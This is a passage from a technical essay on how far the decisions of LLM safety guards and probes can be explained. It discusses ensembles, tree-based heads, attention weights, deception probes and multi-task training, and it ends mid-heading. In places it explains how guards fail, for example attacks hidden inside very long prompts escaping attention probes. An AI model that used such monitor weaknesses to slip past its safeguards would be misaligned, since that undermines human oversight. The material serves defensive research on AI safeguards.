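*JavelinGuard* also rates the designs for interpretability in words such as "Limited" and "Moderate", but it doesn't rate Ashwina. The ratings are the developers' opinion of their own designs and don't come from an experiment. The developers could have tested, for example, whether reviewers could predict a guard's verdicts from its explanations.

They recommend Vaishnava, Ashwina or Sharanga to users who care most about simplicity or interpretability. They argue that Vaishnava's random forest helps because it reports feature importances, which show how much the trees relied on each input overall. But the inputs here are the numbers in the encoder's vector, so a reviewer who learns that the 212th number matters still doesn't know which words led to a block.

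How interpretable a tree-based guard is depends a lot on its inputs, and feature importances are easier to use when those inputs have meanings. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026), random forests and XGBoost models classify prompts by named linguistic features, which a language model extracts from the text. XGBoost classified 88.6% of the test prompts correctly, and a random forest did best overall. These figures can't be compared with JavelinGuard's because the datasets differ.

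Sharanga is the most interpretable of the five if the standard is traceability to the token vectors. Its single linear layer lets its output be split exactly among those vectors, which isn't possible with the forest or the deeper heads. The advantage is modest because the split leaves out the encoder, but it follows from the arithmetic rather than anyone's rating.

The ratings don't cover Raudra's separate labels, which could show a reviewer whether it had blocked a prompt as a jailbreak or as a prompt injection. The developers recommend Raudra to users who need that distinction, but they merged the two kinds of attack into one class for all nine benchmarks, so their results don't show how often Raudra's labels identify the right kind.

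### How far the comparison supports a trade-off

The two most accurate designs on JavelinBench are attention-based networks with deep heads. On three of the four mixed benchmarks, a developer who chose Vaishnava for its feature importances would miss far more attacks than one who chose Mahendra or Raudra. If one accepts the ratings, this can be read as an observed trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

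The comparison between Sharanga7 and the tree-based guards doesn't fit that reading, because accuracy and traceability fell together. Replacing one linear layer with a hundred trees made the guard more complicated and its decisions harder to trace back to the text, and it also raised the share of missed attacks on JavelinBench, ToxicChat and ImprovedLLM. An operator who switched from Vaishnava to Mahendra would get a much better guard and lose only a list of important vector coordinates.

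Testing Rudin's claim would require a guard whose reasoning people can follow from the text to the verdict, built as carefully as its competitors. None of the five qualifies, because they all rely on an encoder that nobody can interpret. JavelinGuard's results are good evidence that, with ModernBERT and this training data, attention-based heads catch more attacks than these tree-based heads, but we can learn little from them about how much less accurate an interpretable guard would be.

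The developers chose the accurate designs for their next system. Albrethsen and colleagues built DeepContext, which follows a conversation over many turns, on Mahendra's attention pooling and Raudra's multi-task framework, and did not use the tree-based heads. They propose adding fixed rules to make its decisions explainable and provide an audit trail, but leave that to future work.

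## Whether combining several models makes a block harder to explain

Combining several neural guards doesn't make a block much harder to explain, because a single neural guard is already opaque. Combining simple models reduces explainability more, because people could have followed each one on its own. How the models are combined also matters, because some methods keep a record of what each model contributed and others leave no separate models to inspect.

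### Votes, averages and maximum scores

Suppose three guards give "How to kill a computer process?" scores of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.35, and the threshold for blocking is 0.50. A majority vote allows the question, because only one score passes the threshold. Averaging the scores gives 0.55, which blocks the question, and using the highest score also blocks it. The three scores are the same in each case, so an explanation of the block has to include the rule that combined them.

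These rules are easy to trace. The average splits exactly into 0.30, 0.13 and 0.12, one part per guard. Under the maximum rule, the first guard's score alone determined the result. If that guard detects only violence, the operator can tell the user that the system classified the question as violent. The operator still doesn't know why the guard scored it 0.90, but would have had the same problem running that guard alone.

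Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, tested a maximum-score ensemble built from OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and a classifier called ToxicChat-T5. They measured AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on a threshold. Across six benchmarks, the ensemble averaged 0.816 and its best member averaged 0.776. On TwinSafety, a set of closely matched safe and unsafe prompts that Kang and Li wrote, the ensemble scored 0.653, while Llama Guard alone scored 0.737. The maximum rule may partly explain the lower score, because if one model wrongly gives a safe prompt a high score, the ensemble's score is high even when the other models' scores are low.

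### Weights that change, and members that disappear

*AEGIS* (2024), an early design for guard ensembles, uses only one guard per message, drawn at random with chances proportional to the guards' weights. Each guard starts with a weight of 1, and feedback on the decisions then changes the weights. If three guards have weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, their chances of judging the next message are 50%, 30% and 20%.

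The design comes with a guarantee about regret, the extra loss compared with using the best single guard throughout. For T messages and K guards, where ℓ_t(i) is the loss of guard i on message t and I_t is the guard drawn, the expected regret is

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(I_t) - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i)\right] = O\!\left(\sqrt{T \log K}\right)$$

The bound on regret per message therefore shrinks as traffic grows, falling to a tenth after a hundred times as many messages. This guarantee covers only the quality of the decisions. To explain one of them, the operator needs a log of which guard the system drew and what the weights were at the time, because the same question might get through in the morning and be blocked in the afternoon even though no guard has changed. With that log, the operator has only one guard's verdict to explain.

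*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) combines the parameters of several trained guards into one network, UniGuard, and searches for the best weighting of the originals. A merged network needs only one run per message, but it leaves an operator less to inspect because there are no separate votes to read. *UniGuard* (2026) describes an unrelated guard with the same name, which is a single model with attention pooling.

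The operator could run the original guards on the blocked message, but the merged guard does not compute its score from theirs. For example, suppose each guard's score is the product of two parameters. One guard has parameters 3 and 1, and another has 1 and 3, so both give a score of 3. Averaging their parameters gives 2 and 2, so the merged guard's score is 4. Real networks also multiply parameters from successive layers, and the merging methods for UniGuard are more elaborate than averaging.

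Searching for good weightings raised F1 by 0.55 on a set of prompt injections, 0.31 on ToxicChat and 0.68 on an Nvidia safety dataset, probably in points out of 100. If so, the gains are small compensation for losing the record of how each model voted.

### Written rules over category scores

In Kang and Li's system, R²-Guard, people write the rules that combine the scores. Separate models estimate how likely a message is to fall into each category, such as violence or self-harm. The system also uses an initial estimate of how likely the message is to be unsafe. Rules such as "violence implies unsafe" connect the categories to the verdict, and each rule has a numerical weight.

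The system considers every combination of yes and no for the categories and the verdict. It gives each combination μ the value

$$F(\mu) = \prod_i p_i^{\mu_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\mu_i} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{j:\ \mu \text{ satisfies rule } j} w_j\Big)$$

where p_i is the estimated probability of item i and w_j is the weight of rule j. The first part reflects the models' scores, and the second favours combinations that obey the rules. Suppose the violence model wrongly gives the computer question 0.8, the initial unsafe estimate is 0.4, and the only rule is "violence implies unsafe" with a weight of 2. Obeying the rule then multiplies a combination's value by e², about 7.39.

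| Violence | Unsafe | From the scores | Obeys the rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
| No | No | 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |

The final probability of "unsafe" is the total of the two unsafe rows divided by the total of all four, or 2.95/4.32 = 0.68. Without the rule, it would be 0.40. A reviewer can see that the violence score and this rule together turned an allowed question into a blocked one, and can look for the fault in the violence model. That model is still as hard to explain as any other classifier.

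R²-Guard's readable combination was also more accurate than the maximum-score ensemble. Using the same category models, it raised average AUPRC from 0.816 to 0.869 and scored higher on all six benchmarks. It took at most about a tenth of a second longer per prompt. Kang and Li were testing their own system, and one of the benchmarks was theirs, but the result suggests that developers can make the combining step readable without giving up accuracy.

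The jailbreak results are less informative. R²-Guard caught about 99% of attacks on average and the ensemble caught 75%, but the dataset contains only unsafe prompts and the threshold was fixed at 0.5. A rule like "violence implies unsafe" can only raise the score, so some of the improvement may come from blocking more messages in general, including safe ones.

Someone also has to define the categories and write down how they relate, and the number of combinations doubles with each new category. Kang and Li reduced this second problem by reasoning over groups of related categories in turn, which took 6% of the time and gave the same average AUPRC. The system can learn the rule weights from simulated scores, without labelled messages. Adding a category requires a new category model and new rules, but the existing models don't need retraining.

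### Trees that share one encoder

Vaishnava and Ashwina, the tree-based guards in *JavelinGuard*, are a different kind of ensemble, in which all the trees take the same vector from one encoder as input. A reviewer can trace a message's exact path through each tree, but a typical step on that path tests a single number in the vector, such as the 512th, which the encoder computed from the whole message rather than from any one word. The step doesn't correspond to a policy rule either, because training doesn't require any single number to represent a concept such as violence.

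JavelinGuard first trains the encoder with a temporary head, then replaces the head with trees. A linear head uses only a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. If every vector were rotated in the same way and the head's weights were adjusted to match, all the scores would stay the same, but coordinate 512 would be a mixture of many old coordinates. Trees trained on the rotated vectors would give different coordinates high importance. The importance of coordinate 512 therefore depends partly on how the encoder happens to arrange its information.

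Even if every coordinate had a clear meaning, feature importances would have a second limitation. They describe the forest's behaviour over many messages, not its decision on a particular one. Suppose a tree first tests coordinate 7 and labels the 10% of messages with a high value unsafe. It then tests coordinate 512 on the other 90%. Coordinate 512 may get the highest importance overall, but the tree did not use it to label any message in the first group. An operator who cites it to explain why one of those messages was blocked would be wrong.

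### When exact explanations take too long

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how long a computer needs to answer exact questions about a model's decision. For example, a simple guard that blocks any message that contains "kill" and doesn't mention a program would block "How to kill someone?" The minimum change required is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the decision. Here it is one, since removing "kill" or mentioning a program is enough. A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Here that set is the presence of "kill" and the absence of any mention of a program.

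In the table, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

| Question about one decision | One tree | Tree ensemble | One linear model | Linear ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Fast | NP-complete | Fast | NP-complete |
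| Is a given set of features a sufficient reason? | Fast | coNP-complete | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The difficulty comes from the vote. If a developer wants to block any message that matches at least one of three rules, they can build one tree per rule and add two trees that always vote to block. Three of the five votes make a majority, so a single match is enough. A voting ensemble can reproduce a rule list of any length this way, and exact questions about long lists can be very hard to answer even though each rule is simple. Bassan and colleagues show that making the individual trees smaller doesn't solve the problem.

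Combining two linear models is enough to make a block hard to explain. Suppose one model votes to block when a weighted sum of the features is above a target, and the other when the sum is below it. If one vote is enough for a block, the ensemble allows a message only when the sum equals the target exactly. Finding a change that gets a blocked message through then means choosing numbers from a set that add up to a given total, an NP-complete problem called subset sum. Finding the smallest sufficient reason reaches its hardest complexity class with five linear models.

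Trees are more forgiving if there are only a few. For a fixed number of trees, the time needed to find the smallest change, check a sufficient reason or compute SHAP values grows only as a power of the trees' size. The smallest sufficient reason is an exception, because it is already NP-complete for one tree. The exact methods work through combinations of leaves, the end points of the trees. Each message ends at one leaf per tree, so k trees with m leaves each have up to m^k combinations. Three trees with 64 leaves have 262,144, which a computer can check quickly. Ashwina has 100 trees of depth six, and hence up to 64 leaves each:

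$$64^{100} = 2^{600} \approx 4 \times 10^{180}$$

No computer could check that many combinations. This is a worst case, since many of the combinations contradict each other. Researchers have also used logic solvers to find exact explanations for some tree ensembles. Bassan and colleagues still recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter.

They define interpretability as ease of computation, not ease of reading. A single tree with 10,000 leaves would count as interpretable, though nobody could understand it all. Their result does support the idea that three short rule lists can vote and remain easy to explain, because both a computer and a reader can handle a few small models.

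### Why networks don't show the same gap

For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues found no such gap between one model and an ensemble. An engineer can combine several networks into one larger network that gives the same answers by placing them side by side and adding a layer that counts their votes. This conversion is fast, so any method that explained single networks quickly would also explain ensembles quickly. No such method is known for the questions above, because they are already as hard for one network as for many.

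This matters most for guards, since nearly all of them are neural networks. No practical method can guarantee finding the smallest change that would reverse a single neural guard's block, so an operator who replaces that guard with a vote of three doesn't lose that ability. Approximate explanations do take more computing. LIME, for example, takes three times as much because it has to run all three guards on every altered copy of a message.

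The result also shows that the hardness of tree ensembles is only part of the difficulty. Even if a computer could find the smallest change for Ashwina's trees, it would be a list of coordinates to alter. Turning that list into a change of words would require searching through the encoder, which is itself a neural network. Replacing the 100 trees with one would make the smallest change in coordinates easy to find, but finding the smallest change in words would be as hard as before.

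### How SHAP can be hard for votes and fast for sums

Bassan and colleagues also prove that exact SHAP values are hard to compute for voting ensembles of trees, yet the widely used TreeSHAP method computes them quickly. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) gives its running time as roughly T × L × D² steps, plus a small extra term, for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and depth six, that is about 230,400 steps.

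The two results concern different outputs. TreeSHAP explains a score that is a sum over trees. A feature's SHAP value for a sum is the sum of its SHAP values for the parts, so TreeSHAP can treat each tree separately and add up the results. A vote produces a yes or no that depends on all the trees together, and that final step can't be split in the same way. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) gives fast methods for computing Shapley values for tree ensembles that output a number, and proves that the problem is intractable for tree ensembles that output a class.

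XGBoost adds up its trees' scores before applying a threshold, so TreeSHAP can explain Ashwina's score. But the explanation of a score can differ from the explanation of a block. Suppose three features add 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 to a score that would otherwise be 0, and the guard blocks at 0.45. Those three numbers are the SHAP values for the score. The SHAP values for the block are 1, 0 and 0, because the first feature is enough to pass the threshold and the other two together are not. An operator who told the user that all three features contributed to the block would therefore be wrong, even though all three raised the score.

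TreeSHAP improves on global importances because it gives separate values for each message. But it still assigns those values to the trees' inputs, so for Ashwina it explains a block in terms of coordinates.

Trees can also help explain models that aren't trees. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a tree-based model such as XGBoost to a sample of another model's outputs, then uses the fast methods for trees to estimate the other model's SHAP values. With large samples, this method's errors were often several orders of magnitude smaller than those of competing methods. The model being explained in that comparison was a forest, which favours an approximation by trees, so the advantage may be smaller for a neural guard.

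### What disagreement between models reveals

Two guards with the same design, training data and accuracy may disagree about a message merely because their training started from different random numbers. An ensemble can expose this disagreement, which even a perfect explanation of one guard would miss. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often it happens. They trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published one. On four datasets, at least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34.2% of texts. For a second classifier with 16 versions, the figure was 23.9%.

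These figures count a text as contested if even one version disagrees with the rest, so they tend to rise with the number of versions. Two randomly chosen versions of the first classifier disagreed on 8.3% of texts. The datasets were also difficult. The published classifier was right on 83.4% of texts in the dataset it was trained for and on only 58% to 68% in the other three. But 28.6% of texts were contested even in the first dataset, and versions disagreed on some texts on which all the human annotators had agreed.

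When a guard blocks a message, the random seed used in training may be part of the true reason. LIME and SHAP can't reveal this because they are applied only to the deployed guard. They may correctly identify "kill" as the deciding word, even though an equally accurate guard from another training run would have allowed the message. Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such arbitrariness by studying one model alone. An operator who runs several versions can at least see how many of them block the message.

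Voting reduces the influence of chance, but it helps least on the texts where the verdict is most arbitrary. On contested texts, an average of 14% of the versions gave the minority verdict. For a text with that split, a single randomly trained version gives the minority verdict 14% of the time, and a vote of three does so about 5% of the time. If the versions split 45% to 55%, a vote of three lowers the chance of a minority verdict only from 45% to about 43%.

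Language models that refuse harmful requests show similar instability without any retraining. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled their answers repeatedly with different seeds and temperatures (the temperature sets how random the word choice is). A single answer matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt in evaluations, and voting for high-stakes decisions. These results are for refusals. Many guards are classifiers that give the same score every time, but guards that generate text with some randomness could have the same problem.

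Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, let the ensemble abstain when the vote is close. They train several networks with different seeds and accept the majority verdict only if a coin-flip test rules out a near tie at the 5% level. Five networks can never pass this test, even if they all agree, because five fair coins land the same way 6.25% of the time (2/32). With ten networks, at least nine must agree.

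In experiments on credit, medical and image data, single networks trained with different random seeds disagreed on 4% to 10% of test cases in six datasets, and on 57% in a small seventh dataset, German Credit. Selective ensembles of ten networks never contradicted each other when both gave an answer. They abstained on 3% to 6% of cases in the six datasets and on 29% in German Credit. A guard that abstains would still need another way to handle the message, such as sending it to a human reviewer, but the ensemble would at least have identified which messages have no stable verdict.

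Explanations also became steadier. Black and colleagues calculated attributions from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each feature would change the output. They prove that two networks can give the same verdict on every input but have almost entirely unrelated gradients. In practice, single networks trained on German Credit shared fewer than two of their five most important features on average. When the researchers averaged the attributions within ensembles, agreement on the main measures roughly doubled, and it kept rising as they added networks.

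In the experiments, the ensemble's attributions were more reproducible than those of any single network, which counts against the assumption that adding models always makes explanations worse. This is an advantage for a guard, because a reviewer can't build a policy around highlighted words that change every time the developer retrains it. But reproducible highlights aren't necessarily faithful, since a method that always highlighted the first word of a message would also be reproducible. The experiments also didn't include text, where the features are words that depend heavily on one another.

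## Whether attention weights show which words caused a block

A guard that uses attention pooling computes a weight for every token. An operator can try to explain a block by displaying these weights as a heat map over the message. Each weight shows how large a share of the pooled vector came from that token, but not whether the token's vector raised or lowered the score, or by how much.

### How the weights become a score

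The guard first compares a query vector q with a key vector k_t for each token. The keys may simply be the token vectors. The design in EleutherAI's *attention probes* learns one query in training and uses it for every text. Mahendra, the attention-pooling guard in *JavelinGuard*, instead takes the encoder's vector for a special summary token as its query, so the query changes with each prompt. A function called softmax then turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1:

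$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(q \cdot k_j)}$$

The exponential turns small differences between tokens' scores into large differences in weight. A token that scores 3 higher than another when compared with the query gets about 20 times the weight.

The guard uses the weights to average the token vectors, and a linear head scores the result:

$$s = w \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t + b = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \,(w \cdot h_t)$$

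Each token's contribution is therefore its weight a_t multiplied by its vector score, w · h_t. The query helps determine the weight, and the head determines the vector score. The formula doesn't require a token with a high weight to have a high vector score.

Suppose a guard with zero bias blocks any message that scores above zero, and a user types "Please kill Firefox" to ask for help closing a browser. The numbers below are invented. The last column gives the score after dropping the token and rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1.

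| Token | Weight | Vector score | Contribution | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.625 |
| kill | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.40 | −0.100 |
| Firefox | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.657 |

The contributions sum to 0.31, so the guard blocks the request. A heat map of the weights would highlight "Please", but the guard still blocks the request if that word is removed. Removing "kill", which has the lowest weight, makes the guard allow the request.

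If c_i is the contribution of token i, the score without that token is

$$s_{-i} = \frac{s - c_i}{1 - a_i}$$

The denominator is positive, so dropping a token reverses this guard's block only if the token's contribution is at least as large as the whole score. Only "kill" meets that condition, with a contribution of 0.40 against a score of 0.31. Dropping "Please" raises the score even though its contribution was positive. Its vector score of 0.1 is below the weighted average of 0.31, so its large weight lowered the average.

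This calculation keeps the remaining vectors fixed. If the user deleted "kill", the encoder would compute new vectors for "Please" and "Firefox", and they would get new weights too, so the result could differ from −0.1.

As with plain averaging, each token's vector also carries information from other words, so the 0.40 contribution isn't the effect of "kill" alone. A deep, nonlinear head also prevents the score from being split exactly among the tokens. For example, if the head multiplies two numbers in the pooled vector that came from different tokens, there is no unique way to divide the product between those tokens. Mahendra and Raudra both have deep heads, so their attention weights don't divide the final score among the tokens.

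### The dispute that began in 2019

By 2019, researchers often presented attention weights as explanations. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on models for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models used a BiLSTM, an encoder that reads a text in both directions, so each word's vector can reflect all the other words.

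They ranked the words of each text twice, once by attention weight and once by how strongly each word affected the output, which they measured with gradients and by leaving words out. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the classification datasets. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81.

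Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while holding the vectors fixed. In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and produced practically the same score. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They found very different weights with nearly the same output for many other texts, and argued that a heat map of the original weights was therefore misleading.

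The main exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When it predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were very reliable signs of the disease. For notes without such words, the weights mattered much less. A guard that recognises an attack by a few telltale phrases might behave the same way.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested models that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. As in the worked example, they set a weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the decision changed. Zeroing the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than zeroing a random one, but it left the decision unchanged in most texts.

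They then removed items in order of weight until the decision changed, and repeated this with other rankings. Ranking the weights by their gradients often required fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often required slightly fewer still. For a guard with a linear head, that product gives the same ranking as the contributions in the worked example, so this result favours contributions over weights.

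Much of the problem came from the encoder. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixed only neighbouring words, decisions changed after fewer removals. With no encoder, they changed after far fewer still, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did. But among models that applied attention directly to words, those without an encoder were 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than those with a recurrent one. This trade-off between accuracy and explainability is not universal, since Jain and Wallace's simpler encoders classified texts about as well as their BiLSTM, on easier tasks with only two classes.

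### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the model that computes them. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The average film review has 179 words and the model outputs only one number, so many sets of weights give the same result, as one would expect. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might provide an explanation without being the only one.

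Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all. Making all the weights equal lowered F1 from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. They dropped the news datasets from later tests, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Next, they trained the same model with eight random seeds. The weights changed little between seeds on short film reviews, but varied widely on notes on patients without diabetes. Some of the variation that Jain and Wallace found may therefore be no greater than retraining would cause.

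Wiegreffe and Pinter answered their own objection by training complete second models to copy the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded on all four remaining datasets without losing accuracy. The new weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's but still differed substantially from the originals.

In a final test, they took attention weights from the trained models and imposed them on a simple network that processed each word without its context. If the weights identified useful words, the network should classify texts better with them. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

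| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on every dataset, while the alternative weights did much worse on three of the four. Across whole datasets, trained attention therefore picks out words that matter for the task. But a guard that usually gives high weights to useful words could still block "Please kill Firefox" because of a word with a low weight.

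The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and agreed that alternative weights should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients are not a perfect standard and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. An operator who wants to know which word caused a block needs a faithful explanation, and neither paper showed that attention weights alone can provide one.

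Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, later tested with human participants whether attention is useful as an explanation, rather than whether it is faithful to the model. They chose tasks where attention agreed with other measures of importance, and asked whether it increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it. They concluded that attention still failed as an explanation.

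### Attention in newer safety classifiers

Much recent work applies attention pooling to probes, which are small classifiers that read the hidden vectors of the language model they monitor. The language model has already computed these vectors, so a probe costs very little to run. Attention can also make probes more accurate. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), simple pooling reached an F1 of 73.5 on ToxicChat, and a probe with several attention heads reached 84.5. (An attention head, unlike the classifier head, is one separate set of weights over the tokens.)

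Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their standard attention probe has H attention heads, each with its own query q_h and value vector v_h, which scores the tokens:

$$s = b + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{h,t}\,(v_h \cdot y_t)$$

Here y_t is the vector of token t after a small nonlinear network transforms it. Because the nonlinear step comes before pooling, the score still splits exactly into one contribution per token, summed over the heads. Mahendra's deep head comes after pooling, so its score doesn't split this way. A developer can therefore use a nonlinear network and keep the exact split if the network processes each token separately.

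A heat map that averages the weights over several heads can mislead even when the sum of contributions is exact. If two heads both give "Firefox" a high weight, but one gives it a positive score and the other a negative score, the averaged weight is high even though the contributions cancel out. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note that researchers have found such averages unreliable for explaining what language models generate. Their method learns how much to count each head by removing pieces of text and measuring the effect. Because this calibrates the weights against what the model does, the method can match others that need many removals for every new explanation, with much less computation.

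*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares contributions with weights. Its probes identify relations between things in a text, such as a road that "crosses" a river. For correct predictions, the probe's contribution scores highlighted the relevant word more often than average attention weights or gradients did. The researchers judged this by eye, so it is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. The scores also only weakly matched the words most typical of each relation.

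### When the deciding word lies elsewhere

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on pairs of texts that clearly illustrate the problem of mixed vectors. In both texts of a pair, the model gives the same unfinished fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", but an earlier instruction tells it to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probe receives only the vectors of the unfinished fact, so it can distinguish the two texts only through information those vectors carry from the instruction. A heat map of the unfinished fact might highlight "Pluto", but it wouldn't cover "honest" and "deceptive", the words that made the difference.

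Bajwa and Poesio train each attention probe with three random seeds and average the scores, so no single set of attention weights describes the result. For probes that use a plain average instead of attention, they show a positive or negative score for each token. These scores are more informative than attention weights, but the same word can score differently in different contexts.

Even when attention weights identify the right word, they may not show what the probe detected there. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction for the language model to classify its input before a probe reads the vectors. This helped probes detect malicious inputs in unfamiliar datasets, even when the instruction used meaningless labels. The paper does not claim that its probe detects harmfulness itself.

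### Long messages and single-token spikes

Because the weights must sum to 1, the weight of a harmful phrase depends on how much other text surrounds it. If each of 20 attack tokens gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack receives about 75% of the total weight in a message of 1,000 tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same attack receives about 0.3%.

Kramár and colleagues saw a failure of this kind. Their standard attention probe, trained only on shorter prompts, missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of attacks inside very long prompts. Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate for long attacks to 1.3% but took 22 times the resources. Another design computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. Trained without long prompts, it missed 3.0% of the long attacks and blocked 1.2% of harmless long prompts, while the standard probe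 blocked none of the harmless ones.

The windowed design is also easier to trace, because its score comes from short stretches of text that an operator can look up. In this case, a change that made the probe far better at finding attacks also made it more transparent. But the operator won't necessarily find the attack in those stretches, since their vectors may contain information from earlier in the prompt.

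In short texts, softmax can instead put too much weight on a single token. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) describes a collection of generated stories and probes for features of each story. It reports that softmax pooling often concentrated on one token, and that a weighted average without softmax performed best. A heat map with one bright word can therefore reflect how the model computes its weights, so it isn't a sign that the explanation is reliable.

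### When to follow up a weight

Attention weights are useful clues when replacing the learned weights with equal ones clearly lowers the guard's accuracy, and when the encoder mixes little information between words or a few phrases reliably identify an attack. An operator can then remove the most heavily weighted words first and rerun the whole guard, including the encoder and any deep head, after each removal. This takes much less computation than testing every word.

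A word with a low attention weight can still have caused the block, so the search should include those words too. If the guard has a linear head, it is better to choose which words to remove by ranking the tokens by contribution, which would have put "kill" first. Developers can also train a separate output to mark unsafe words, though that output needs the same kind of check.

Attention weights alone are no evidence of what caused a block if equal weights work just as well, if the weights change substantially on retraining, or if the deciding information may come from text outside the heat map. A reviewer who sees "Please" highlighted knows that its vector made up 60% of the pooled vector, but shouldn't advise the user to avoid the word on that basis.

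## What training on several tasks hides and what it can reveal

A safety classifier trained on several tasks gives several outputs for each message, such as a verdict, a harm category and a list of unsafe words. Whether the extra outputs explain the verdict, as they appear to, depends on how the network computes it, because two tasks can share an encoder and still produce their answers separately.

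### How several losses train one encoder

Training changes a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. A guard with several tasks has one loss L_k per task, and the developer minimises their weighted sum:

$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k$$

Each head learns only from its own task's loss, but the encoder learns from every task's loss. If the verdict task would raise an encoder parameter by 0.03 in one training step and the word-marking task would lower it by 0.01, the parameter rises by 0.02. The finished network holds only the total of these changes, so a developer can't tell from its parameters which task taught the encoder to distinguish killing a process from killing a person. To find out, the developer has to train a second network without one of the tasks and compare the two.

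The weights can strongly affect what the encoder learns. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, trained a network to label the parts of street scenes and estimate depth. With equal weights, its relative depth error was 76.7, compared with 24.5 for a network trained on depth alone. A larger network with equal weights had an error of only 31.9.

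Some developers choose the weights by trial. Those of Raudra, the multi-task guard in *JavelinGuard*, searched a grid of settings and fixed its two label weights at 1.5 and 1.0. Others let the network learn the weights, using a method from Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*. Each task gets a learned number σ_k that stands for how noisy the task is:

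$$L = \sum_k \left( \frac{1}{2\sigma_k^2} L_k + \log \sigma_k \right)$$

A larger σ_k lowers the weight on that task's loss, and the logarithm stops σ_k from growing without limit. Setting the derivative with respect to σ_k to zero gives σ_k² = L_k, so the best weight is 1/(2L_k). A task with a loss of 0.40 gets a weight of 1.25 and a task with a loss of 0.10 gets a weight of 5, so each adds 0.5 to the weighted sum.

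Training may stop before the weights reach these values. In one experiment, Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that weights with a poor starting value took about a quarter of the training to recover. They also found that the method tends to overfit.

The learned weights can't explain why a particular message was blocked, because each task's σ_k is the same for every message. A weight of 5 on word marking means that the task had a low loss in training, not that the marked words count for more in the verdict.

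### Why a score of 0.8 may not mean 80%

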